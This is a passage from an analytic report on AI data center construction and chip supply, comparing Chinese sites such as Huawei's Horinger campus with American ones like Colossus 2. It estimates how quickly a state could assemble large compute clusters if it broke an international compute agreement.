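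Many of these plants are idle much of the time. Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) reports that in the first ten months of 2026 the average Chinese power plant produced as much as it would have in 2,406 hours at full output, 214 hours fewer than a year earlier. That is a third of the hours in the period. The decline is partly due to the growing share of solar and wind, which can't run around the clock. But Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, told Global Times that the figures also show enough leeway to cope with peaks in demand.

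Demand is growing fast too. An official at the National Energy Administration expects it to rise by about 600 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year from 2026 to 2030, partly because of computing, according to Xinhua's *China's annual power consumption increase to reach around 600 bln kWh* (2026). A site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh, or 1.5 percent of one year's growth. Adding 68 such sites in a year would use nearly all of the expected increase, leaving almost no growth for other users.

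### How China approves plants and power lines

The central government sets targets for generation and transmission in five-year plans. Provincial governments approve most coal, wind and solar plants within those targets, and the State Council, China's cabinet, approves each nuclear reactor. State-owned companies build most of the large plants and nearly all of the grid. All land belongs to the state or to village collectives, so residents have little chance of blocking a project that the central government wants.

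Much of China's coal, wind and sunshine is in the north and west, far from the big eastern cities. Ultra-high-voltage lines carry the power across the country with small losses. One of them runs 2,260 kilometers from Hami, in the far western region of Xinjiang, to the city of Chongqing, and can carry 8 GW. Planning started at least two years before construction, which began in August 2023. The line delivered its first power 22 months later, in June 2025. By comparison, the developers of SunZia, a line from New Mexico to Arizona, applied for federal permits in 2008 and began construction in 2023.

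A national surplus doesn't guarantee power at a particular site. In August 2022 a drought cut hydropower in Sichuan province, and the government ordered factories across most of the province to close for more than a week. In the autumn of 2021 many provinces rationed electricity because coal had become too expensive for power plants to buy. Chinese officials readily cut off industrial users in both cases. Local governments keep ranked lists of factories to shut down in a shortage, so a favored AI site would probably keep its power.

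In the windy and sunny provinces of the north and west, the grid sometimes can't take all the wind and solar power because the lines to the east are full. A data center nearby can use that power, but on a calm night it needs coal plants or batteries. Water is scarce in much of the region, and the main buildings at Horinger use evaporative cooling towers, though the cool climate reduces the water they need for much of the year.

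### Steering data centers to the west

The government has encouraged data centers to move closer to this power through a program called "East Data, West Computing", which it outlined in 2021. It approved eight national hubs in early 2022. Four are in Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou, where land and electricity are cheap. According to the University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026), training goes to the western hubs because it can take place far from users, while services that must answer quickly stay near the eastern cities.

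The program started from a large base. According to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), China had 633 large data centers in 2023 but only 60 "intelligent computing centers", the official term for AI sites. The target for 2025 was a national total of 300 quintillion 32-bit operations per second, which can't be converted into H100e because it includes ordinary computing as well as AI.

The program and cheap power have attracted many builders to Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia. By the end of 2025 it had 84 data center projects with a total investment of more than 500 billion yuan ($74 billion), according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). Alibaba, Huawei, Apple and the AI company DeepSeek have built there. Alibaba gets 90 percent of the electricity for its Ulanqab data center from renewable sources.

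The largest AI site in the region that Epoch AI has described in detail is also in Ulanqab. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the campus has 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100e. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may be using it. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 700 MW by the third quarter of 2027, which would still be smaller than Abilene is now.

### Idle data centers

Some of this construction exceeded demand. Chinese press reports in early 2025 said that up to 80 percent of newly built computing capacity was unused. TechRadar's *China's Project Stargate rival is pushing new data centers across the country* describes server farms in western China that often sat idle and a plan to link them. Local officials had wanted investment, and many of the builders had no experience with AI and had not secured customers. The software agency NineTwoThree argues that a system able to push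 through national projects is also poor at stopping useless ones.

Reports of idle capacity can refer to unused chips, racks without servers or buildings without equipment. Only idle chips would give a state computing power immediately. The reports are also getting old. In 2026 the Chinese AI company Moonshot suspended new subscriptions to save computing capacity for existing customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*. Large numbers of usable AI chips are therefore unlikely to be idle now.

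Many of the empty halls would need work before they could power and cool current AI racks. In the northern zone of Huawei's own campus, for example, Cottier and Bye (2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*) found nearly the same three-story buildings as in the other two zones but far less cooling. One building has three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and another has no visible cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye concluded that the zone is unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out of their estimate.

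The refit of Alibaba's campus in Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing, took about 17 months, close to the 15 to 18 months at the Helios bitcoin mine in Texas. Globaia's *Datacenter buildout*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, dates the first new chillers on the existing buildings to July 2024. Three buildings with 85 MW of IT power were ready by September 2025, and all six, with 169 MW, by January 2026. A builder in a hurry could therefore save time by using an idle hall in western China, but could not install its chips there immediately.

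### Horinger

Huawei's campus is outside Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, in a development zone where data centers replaced villages. Work on all three of the campus's zones began on October 8, 2023. The table gives Epoch AI's dates for the five buildings it expects to hold AI chips.

| Building | Earlier progress | Operational | IT power added | H100e added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Structure complete in Feb 2025 | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
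| 4 | Only some cooling towers missing in Feb 2025 | May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 | Shell under construction in Feb 2025 | Aug 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | Shell under construction in Feb 2025 | Dec 2026 (estimate) | 46 MW | 23,000 |
| 6 | Under construction in Aug 2026 | Feb 2028 (estimate) | 135 MW | 37,000 |

The buildings have taken an average of about two years to go from the start of the shell to nearly full operation. Epoch AI based its date for Building 6 on that average and the 550 days it estimates for a similar Huawei building in Wuhu, in eastern China. One report suggests the campus could eventually have 50 buildings, but the plan is unconfirmed.

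Epoch AI could tell that the first buildings were running because satellite images showed their cooling fans turning. A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving fan blade leaves colored "ghosts" in the image. Water vapor above a cooling tower was another clue. Neither sign has appeared at Building 2, so the estimate starts from a completion filing in late September and adds three months for installing the servers.

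The images show cooling equipment but not chips. Cottier and Bye estimate that the first four buildings could support 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's figures for power in use are lower because it assumes that 76 percent of the racks are occupied, the reported rate for the whole development zone. To identify the chips, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips come into use four months after they are sold. This gave about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100e in total. The 90 percent confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000.

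Cottier and Bye put Horinger's computing capacity at about 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, based on an estimate of 1.112 million H100e for the American site. With Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.475 million, the share is 5.5 percent. Horinger is still one of the largest AI data centers in China. Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it, the VNET campus in Ulanqab and Huawei's site in Wuhu.

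### Why Horinger grew slowly

Horinger's first building took 20 months, only a few months longer than the first stages at New Carlisle and Abilene. The sites differ mainly in size. New Carlisle opened with 398 MW of IT power, more than nine times as much as Horinger's first building, and then added 57 MW a month. Horinger added about 9 MW a month between June 2025 and August 2026.

Limited construction capacity doesn't explain this well. Building 4 lacked only some cooling towers in February 2025, and crews had nearly finished the paving and landscaping around it by June 2025. The remaining towers were in place by March 2026, and the building was running in May 2026. Suppliers elsewhere deliver cooling towers in less than a year, and a builder in a hurry wouldn't have landscaped the site so long before it could use the building. Crews hadn't started Building 3 by August 2026, although they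 had begun clearing its zone almost three years earlier.

China as a whole has also built much faster than one would expect from Horinger. Ken Liu, an analyst at the bank UBS quoted in *Leaders are hoping it will make up for its weakness in chips*, says China added 5 GW of AI data centers in two years and expects another 25 GW by 2029. Even at constant full power, those 25 GW would use about 219 TWh a year, less than a tenth of the growth in electricity demand that officials expect from 2026 to 2029.

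Weak demand may have played a part early on. Building 4 was nearly finished in the first half of 2025, when reports of idle capacity were common. The 76 percent occupancy rate also fits this explanation, but it covers the whole zone, including ordinary data centers. Racks would also be empty if their chips hadn't arrived. Weak demand is a much less convincing explanation by 2026, when companies like Moonshot were short of computing power.

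A shortage of chips fits the whole period better. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and Horinger had received about 11 percent of them by August. Huawei could have filled the campus faster by sending it more chips, but other customers would then have received fewer. A developer has little reason to rush a building when chips are that scarce. Satellite images alone can't distinguish a lack of chips from a decision to give Horinger low priority. Either way, Horinger's two years per building is a poor guide to how fast China could build for a breakout.

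The fastest Chinese projects are harder to document. According to *The Mirror Scarcity*, a large Chinese company could "in principle" build a 100 MW training campus in Ulanqab within a year, but the paper gives no example. Tom's Hardware relays a Bloomberg report that the Chinese AI company Z.ai has finished a 1 GW data center with only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. The report relies on one unnamed person and doesn't give the location, cost or construction time. If the gigawatt is IT power, filling the site at Horinger's ratio of power to chips would take about 660,000 chips, nearly three-quarters of the 910Cs sold by the end of March. Much of the building may therefore stay empty for some time.

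### The energy penalty

Huawei's chips need more electricity for the same computing. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100e, 2.5 times as much as Colossus 2. The table adds three other cases, including Zhangbei. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* lists Nvidia H20 chips at that site.

| Site | Main chips | IT power per H100e | H100e per gigawatt of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia Blackwell | 0.84 kW | 1,180,000 |
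| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 1.8 kW | 560,000 |
| Horinger, August 2026 | Ascend 910C | 2.1 kW | 480,000 |
| Horinger, Building 6 (planned) | Ascend 950DT | 3.6 kW | 270,000 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 5.3 kW | 190,000 |

The ratio for Horinger is uncertain because the number of chips is uncertain. If the power estimate is right, the confidence interval for capacity implies a ratio between 1.2 and 4.7 kilowatts. The real range is probably narrower, since a mistake about the size of the buildings would shift the power and chip estimates in the same direction. The estimate for the Ulanqab campus is similar, but it depends on the same kind of assumptions about chips.

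Zhangbei has the worst ratio although its chips come from Nvidia. They are H20s, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules, and each counts as only 0.15 H100e. The H20's fast memory, however, makes it better at running finished models than its peak speed suggests.

Building 6 looks like a step backwards. Epoch AI assumes the building will have room for 100,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips and will be 76 percent full. Those 76,000 chips would draw 135 MW and provide 37,000 H100e, which works out to 3.6 kW per H100e.

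Part of the decline is real. The 950DT performs about 1 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as an H100, while a 910C counts as 0.76 H100e. Huawei made the two computing dies in each chip about 40 percent smaller, according to Epoch AI's study of the company's plans. It probably did so because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. Taiwan's TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, but the 950DT depends much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose process is less mature.

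The power estimate is weaker evidence. It implies about 1.8 kilowatts of IT power per 950DT chip, compared with 1.5 per chip at Horinger today, and nobody can check it against the cooling equipment until the building is finished. If each 950DT needed only 1.5 kilowatts, the ratio would be 3.1, still much worse than now. To match the present campus, each would have to use only about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the servers and network.

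Peak 8-bit speed may also understate the 950DT's performance in practice. The chip's memory can move 4 terabytes a second, about a quarter more than the 910C's. It also supports 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which many developers use for training, while the 910C's 8-bit speed is for whole numbers. The 950DT could therefore do more useful work per kilowatt than the 910C in some training runs, even though its H100e figure is lower.

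DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The chips would provide about 80,000 H100e, almost exactly what Horinger has now. But at the power per chip implied by Epoch AI's figures, they would need about 285 MW, two-thirds more than Horinger uses.

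### Can cheap power make up for weaker chips?

*Leaders are hoping it will make up for its weakness in chips* describes the argument that China's electricity supply can compensate for its weaker chips. Huawei's chips are less powerful than American ones, but using many of them together can close the gap, and the extra electricity this requires matters less where electricity is cheap. In March 2026 China's prime minister, Li Qiang, promised new projects to coordinate computing capacity with electricity supply. Construction also costs less in China because labor is cheaper and building times are shorter, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*.

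The electricity part of this argument is sound. Matching Colossus 2 at Horinger's efficiency would take 3.1 GW of IT power, or 3.9 GW of facility power at an assumed PUE of 1.25. Over a year, that would use 34 TWh, about 6 percent of one year's expected growth in Chinese demand. With the planned 950DTs, the share would be about 10 percent. At an assumed 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity that 910Cs would need beyond what Colossus 2 uses would cost roughly $1 billion a year. That is small compared with the roughly $47 billion cost of a site like Colossus 2, based on the price of about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power implied by Epoch AI's figures for Horinger.

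Higher electricity bills still matter to companies. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia subsidize power for data centers that use Chinese chips, in some cases paying half the bill, according to NineTwoThree. A government that wanted a breakout could pay the extra cost itself.

China's difficulty is getting enough chips. Matching Colossus 2 would take about 1.9 million Ascend 910Cs, more than twice as many as Huawei had sold by March. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. Cheap power helps a country only if it has enough chips to use it.

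Using more chips also makes a cluster harder to run. Huawei's CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips across 16 racks and provides about 290 H100e, while a single Nvidia rack with 72 chips provides about 180. Huawei's system needs many more connections for each unit of computing, and every connection can fail or slow the others down.

The software for Chinese chips is another weakness. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia's after Huawei's engineers couldn't get a training run to finish. This problem has become less serious. In June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model reportedly trained only on Ascend chips, which led the rankings of open-weight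 models within a week.

The balance could also shift if China gets more chips. A contributor to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a LessWrong forum discussion, thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in computing after 2030. By then, China might have mastered extreme ultraviolet lithography, which the most advanced chip factories use to print circuits, and American builders might have run short of power.

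Imports could have a similar effect sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The H200 has about the same peak speed as the H100, so at Colossus 1's ratio of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, three million would need 4.2 GW of IT power. China has enough electricity for that, but it would need suitable halls with nearly as much capacity as all the AI data centers it built in the past two years. Some idle buildings could help, but China would have to build the rest, and construction speed would matter far more than it has at Horinger.

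## Whether chips or facilities arrive last

Whether chips or facilities arrive last depends on how fast the state receives chips and how fast builders can finish halls with the power to run them.

### Rates of construction and supply

Colossus 2 added an average of 61 MW of IT power a month between the first site work in February 2025 and mid-June 2026. That is enough for about 72,000 H100e a month at 0.85 kilowatts each. The figures for the end of November give nearly the same average, 59 MW and 70,000 H100e. If the site reaches 1,531 MW in late February 2027, as Epoch AI projected in August, the average will be 64 MW.

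A state with a million H100e of usable chips in storage would need about 14 months to house them at this rate, and construction would be the bottleneck from the start. But few chips are in storage. The world had more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and most were presumably in working data centers. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025. The US government could take over those machines without moving them, as long as they were ungoverned.

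A state that has to buy or make its chips depends on how many are supplied each month. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, or 23 million H100e, and Huawei to produce 1.5 million, or 880,000 H100e. The table converts these totals into monthly rates. It also includes a large import of Nvidia H200s by China, a case the Council on Foreign Relations considered. The last column divides the power the chips need by Colossus 2's rate of 61 MW a month.

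| Supply | H100e a month | IT power needed a month | Sites needed at Colossus 2's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Nvidia's 2026 output | 1,900,000 | 1,600 MW | 27 |
| Three million H200s in a year | 250,000 | 350 MW | 6 |
| All of Huawei's 2026 output | 73,000 | 190 MW | 3 |
| Huawei's 2026 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 10,000 | 30 MW | Half of one |

The power figures assume that Nvidia's output matches Colossus 2's efficiency, that each H200 needs 1.4 kilowatts, and that each Huawei chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, as at Horinger. Nvidia's newest chips are more efficient, so Nvidia's output would need somewhat less power than the table shows.

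A site growing at Colossus 2's pace could absorb only about a third of Huawei's chip output. Chips would be the limit unless the Chinese government sent the site more than that share, in which case construction would be. Horinger received about 11 percent of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs.

China can also build at many sites at once. UBS says China added 5 GW of AI data centers in two years, or about 210 MW a month, which is slightly more than Huawei's entire chip output needs. Some of that space went to chips from Nvidia and other Chinese companies, so chip supply and data center space have grown at roughly similar rates. The past building rate is therefore weak evidence of how fast China could build if it had more chips.

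Buying chips is the least certain of the options. China legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI, though most were models that Nvidia had slowed down to meet export rules. CNAS, a Washington think tank, reports in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that sales of the H200 stalled in March 2026 and Nvidia gave the manufacturing capacity to its next generation of chips. Under a multi-keyholder agreement, new chips on the open market would presumably be locked. A government that controlled a chip company could order unlocked ones, but Epoch AI allows five months from the start of work on a memory wafer to a finished chip. Most of Nvidia's chips also come from TSMC in Taiwan, where an American priority order would not apply.

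### Evidence that facilities are the limit

The best-known report of chips without power comes from Microsoft. In a late 2025 interview, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company was short of "warm shells" to plug chips into, not short of chips. He meant empty buildings that already have power and other infrastructure, according to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*. Without enough buildings near power, he said, "you may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory" (Redmond Magazine, 2025).

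Nadella did not say how many chips were idle or for how long. Microsoft has since sped up. In April Microsoft (2026) told investors that it had added a gigawatt of capacity in one quarter and opened its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin six weeks early. In July Microsoft (2026) reported adding another gigawatt and said that over the previous year it had nearly halved the time from a chip's delivery to its first use in its largest regions. A gigawatt a quarter is about 330 MW a month, more than five times the average at Colossus 2, but Microsoft's capacity is spread across dozens of sites and includes ordinary cloud computing.

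Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said on the July call that processors have shorter lead times than land and buildings, so the company can order them late. This suggests that a large, established customer can still get chips faster than it can build. But Hood was explaining how Microsoft would avoid overbuilding, so she had reason to stress how flexible its orders were. In October she said that spending had been lower partly because capacity Microsoft expected from other companies was delayed (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). She also said that demand still exceeded supply. Neither statement shows whether the missing capacity lacked buildings, power or chips.

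Power delays have continued across the industry. *The AI race is hitting an energy wall* (Mills, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 86 projects that developers had canceled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026. One of the bank's executives called power "probably the forever bottleneck". But Goldman linked 76 of the 86 to local opposition, which a government can often override or avoid by choosing another site, so the count is better evidence of what slows private developers than of what would slow a state.

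The twelve unconnected tents at Meta's Prometheus campus are more direct evidence, but only if Meta already had chips for them, which satellite and drone images cannot show.

### Evidence that chips are the limit

CNAS argues that the tightest constraint on American AI companies moved from power in 2024 and 2025 to chip production in 2026. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and was now chips again. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports that TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in January that cloud companies had told him they had started arranging power five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck.

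The shortage begins in the factories that make the chips' processors and memory. Nvidia, Google and Amazon are all moving to the same TSMC production process, N3. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate that AI will take just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. They expect TSMC to fall short of demand for two years, because it must build more clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, before it can install more machines. CNAS estimates that a new chip factory takes two to four years to build, which is longer than Colossus 2 or New Carlisle took to reach a gigawatt.

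AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. HBM takes about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Manufacturers cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money, and the plants they are building now will take years to open.

CNAS also points out that renting an H100 costs more now than it did several years ago, even though newer chips are much faster. This strongly suggests that computing power is scarce, but it is weak evidence of why. A shortage of powered buildings would also raise chip rental prices, because nobody can rent out a chip that has no electricity.

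The two shortages also affect each other. As CNAS notes, a company that expects to run out of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. There are then too few chips when the power arrives. This may explain why Microsoft complained about power a few months before OpenAI complained about chips.

The chip shortage matters much less to a government with first claim on American supply than it does to the industry. A million H100e is about 4 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output, or 16 days of production. Taking them would leave other customers slightly worse off but would not require a new factory. The government could also draw on phone makers' capacity. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of phone makers' N3 wafers to AI would yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, if there were enough memory and packaging capacity to finish them.

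China's government has far fewer chips to draw on. Huawei makes less than a million H100e a year, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits its output. Huawei built many of its recent chips with foreign HBM that it stockpiled before export controls took effect or smuggled in afterwards. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Chinese-made HBM is enough for only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips, and half of the 1.5 million use slower memory instead. With domestic HBM alone, Huawei could reach about 1 million H100e a year by 2028. Even smuggling ten times that much memory would leave it at about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

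### A national project with 27 million H100e

In a 2025 study of a possible "AI Manhattan Project", Berg and Ho also concluded that chips would run short before power. They imagined the US government combining the country's AI chips and spending about $244 billion a year, the same share of the economy as the Apollo program at its peak. By their projection, the project could have 27 million H100e by the end of 2027 and would need 7.4 GW to run them in one place. They thought gas plants already planned for 2027, with a capacity of 8.8 GW, could supply that power.

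Those figures imply 0.27 kilowatts per H100e. At Colossus 2's 0.85 kilowatts, 27 million H100e would need 23 GW of IT power, more than three times as much. That 0.27 kilowatts is also far below the average for existing chips, which is about 0.67 kilowatts per H100e based on The Decoder's figures for the world's stock. The Decoder's figures probably cover only the chips themselves, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a data center's total power at roughly twice its chips' rated power.

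Berg and Ho's assumptions explain most of the gap. They started from a server that holds eight H100s and draws 10.2 kilowatts, a PUE of 1.1 and a utilization of 40 percent:

10.2 kW ÷ 8 × 1.1 × 0.4 = 0.56 kW per H100e

They also assumed that chips become 40 percent more efficient each year. Two years of that improvement roughly halves the requirement, to about their figure of 0.27 kilowatts. The table shows how each assumption changes the total for 27 million H100e.

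| Calculation | Power |
|---|---|
| H100 servers, PUE of 1.1 | 38 GW |
| With the assumed gains in efficiency | 18.5 GW |
| With 40 percent utilization as well | 7.4 GW |
| Colossus 2's efficiency, IT power only | 23 GW |
| Colossus 2's efficiency, PUE of 1.1 | 25 GW |
| Colossus 2's efficiency, PUE of 1.4 | 32 GW |

The utilization factor causes most of the error in the power estimate. Training runs often achieve about 40 percent of a chip's peak speed, so the factor is reasonable for estimating how much computing a project can do. But a chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed still draws most of its rated power, because moving data also takes energy. The power supply also has to cover the moments when all the chips are busy. Without this factor, the estimate would have been 18.5 GW.

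The rest of the gap comes from efficiency. Berg and Ho assumed that the average chip would need about half as much IT power per H100e as the H100 server in their calculation, but Colossus 2 needs about two-thirds as much. Their assumption may still be right for 2027. Nvidia says its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the Blackwell chips at Colossus 2. That figure may not apply to peak 8-bit speed, but even a smaller gain would lower the average power per H100e as Rubin chips replace older ones.

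The chip estimate has held up better and may have been too low. The world had 15 million H100e in January, and Nvidia's expected 2026 shipments would bring the total to about 38 million. If the five American companies keep their 71 percent share, they will own about 27 million by the end of 2026, a year earlier than Berg and Ho projected for the whole project. Some of those chips are outside the United States.

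The claim that planned gas plants could power all the chips in one place is wrong. Even with the assumed efficiency gains, the project would need twice the 8.8 GW due in 2027 and about 18 sites as large as Colossus 2 is now. But most of the chips already have power where they are. A government that left them there and trained across many sites would have to solve a networking problem, but could avoid most of the construction. Berg and Ho's conclusion that power would not be the bottleneck therefore holds for a project spread across existing data centers, but not for a single site.

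### Four worked examples

The examples below apply the earlier timing formula (arrival of the last necessary item, plus installation) to a government that decides on January 1, 2027, to break an agreement. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, not published forecasts, though the construction times come from real sites.

- Emptying and adapting halls that already have power and cooling takes one to three months, or one to two for a small cluster.
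- Converting a warehouse for 100,000 H100e takes four to nine months before installation. With installation, that is roughly the pace of the two Colossus sites plus some time for planning.
- A new site for a million H100e follows Colossus 2 in the fast case and New Carlisle in the slow one, after one to three months of planning. These times include installation.
- Bought chips arrive after one to four months for the small cluster, two to six for 100,000 H100e and three to nine for a million.
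- In ready halls or a converted warehouse, installation takes one month for the small cluster and one to three for 100,000 H100e. A million H100e of Nvidia chips takes three to six months. Chinese factories deliver Ascend chips gradually, so only the last batch adds time, one to three months.
- Huawei keeps producing at its 2026 rate, and the government takes between half and all of its output.

| Goal | Starting point | Chips running | Usual limit |
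|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 H100e | Chips and powered hall | March to April 2027 | Emptying the hall |
| 5,000 H100e | Powered hall, chips bought | March to June 2027 | Chips |
| 100,000 H100e | Chips and powered halls | March to July 2027 | Preparing halls, installation |
| 100,000 H100e | Powered halls, chips bought | April to October 2027 | Chips |
| 100,000 H100e | Empty warehouse, chips held or bought | June 2027 to January 2028 | Power and cooling |
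| 1 million H100e, Nvidia | Chips and powered halls | May to October 2027 | Installation |
| 1 million H100e, Nvidia | Powered halls, chips bought | July 2027 to April 2028 | Chips |
| 1 million H100e, Nvidia | Half the halls, chips held or bought | March to September 2028 | Facilities |
| 1 million H100e, Nvidia | No halls, chips held or bought | May 2028 to May 2029 | Facilities |
| 1 million H100e, Ascend | 690,000 H100e in use, halls for the rest | June 2027 to January 2028 | Chips |
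| 1 million H100e, Ascend | Powered halls, no chips | April 2028 to July 2029 | Chips |
| 1 million H100e, Ascend | No halls, no chips | May 2028 to July 2029 | Depends on the share of Huawei's output |

The dates are for running chips. A training run of 100 days would add a little over three months to each.

Many existing data centers can already power a small cluster of 5,000 H100s, so a state would not need to build a new facility. Such a cluster would still be about 300 times the limit of 16 H100s in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If an agreement prohibits capabilities that need only a few thousand chips, its designers can't count on construction to delay a state, only on the time it needs to get the chips.

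A cluster of **100,000 H100e** needs about 85 MW with Nvidia's current chips. A state that has the chips but no powered space could have them running in five months if it matched Colossus 1, or in a year if it started with more planning and built at Colossus 2's pace. Using a working data center with enough power would save three to six months. If the chips were still on order, it would save only two or three months, because the chips would arrive after the halls were ready.

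The same capacity would take about 170,000 Ascend chips and 260 MW at the 2026 mix of models. Huawei could make the chips in six weeks if the government took its entire output, and construction would then be the limit for a state without ready halls. If the government took only 11 percent, the share Horinger received, production would take a year, and the warehouse could be ready before the chips.

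**A million H100e of Nvidia chips.** Construction causes the most delay in this case. The site needs 850 MW of IT power, and a state starting from nothing would wait 16 to 28 months for it. Chips would arrive last only if deliveries were below about 67,000 H100e a month, or 3.5 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output. The US government could easily get that many, but a country that relied on smuggling probably couldn't, and its halls would be finished before all the chips arrived.

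At Colossus 2, the first 490 MW took over 13 months and the next 456 MW took about two. At that pace, a state that started with half of the space ready (425 MW) would finish only about two months earlier, though it could run half its chips within the first year. At New Carlisle's steadier pace, it would save about eight months. A state with all 850 MW ready would save about a year or more, so existing data centers are far more valuable than partly finished ones.

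At the 2026 mix of Ascend models, a million H100e is about 1.7 million chips and needs about 2.6 GW of IT power, or three new sites each a little smaller than Colossus 2 was in June. If the Chinese government took all of Huawei's output, the chips would be ready in 14 months. Building the three sites in parallel at Colossus 2's pace would take 16 to 18 months, so the facilities would arrive last, by two to four months. If the government took half the output, the chips would take 27 months and arrive well after the sites were finished.

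A government that took over Ascend chips already in use would be much faster. The 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026 provide about 690,000 H100e, and the remaining 310,000 H100e would take four to nine months to make. But the seized chips would be spread across many owners and sites, and their current users would lose them.

Two of the assumptions favor China. The first is that domestic factories replace stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory in 2027. Chips with that memory made up more than a third of Huawei's 2026 output, measured in H100e. If domestic factories didn't replace it, a million H100e would take 22 months or more instead of 14, and chips would arrive last even if the government took every chip. The second assumption is that the chips perform as well as their H100e ratings imply. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek's researchers found that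 the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, not 76 percent as its rating implies. At that level, matching a million H100s would take about a quarter more chips and power.

Facilities could become the limit for China as a whole by the time any multi-keyholder agreement is in force. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. Even if Huawei's chips were then as efficient as those at Colossus 2, a year's output would need 10 to 15 GW of IT power. UBS's forecast for new AI data centers in China by 2029 comes to roughly 8 GW a year, so China would have to build faster than that to use all its chips.
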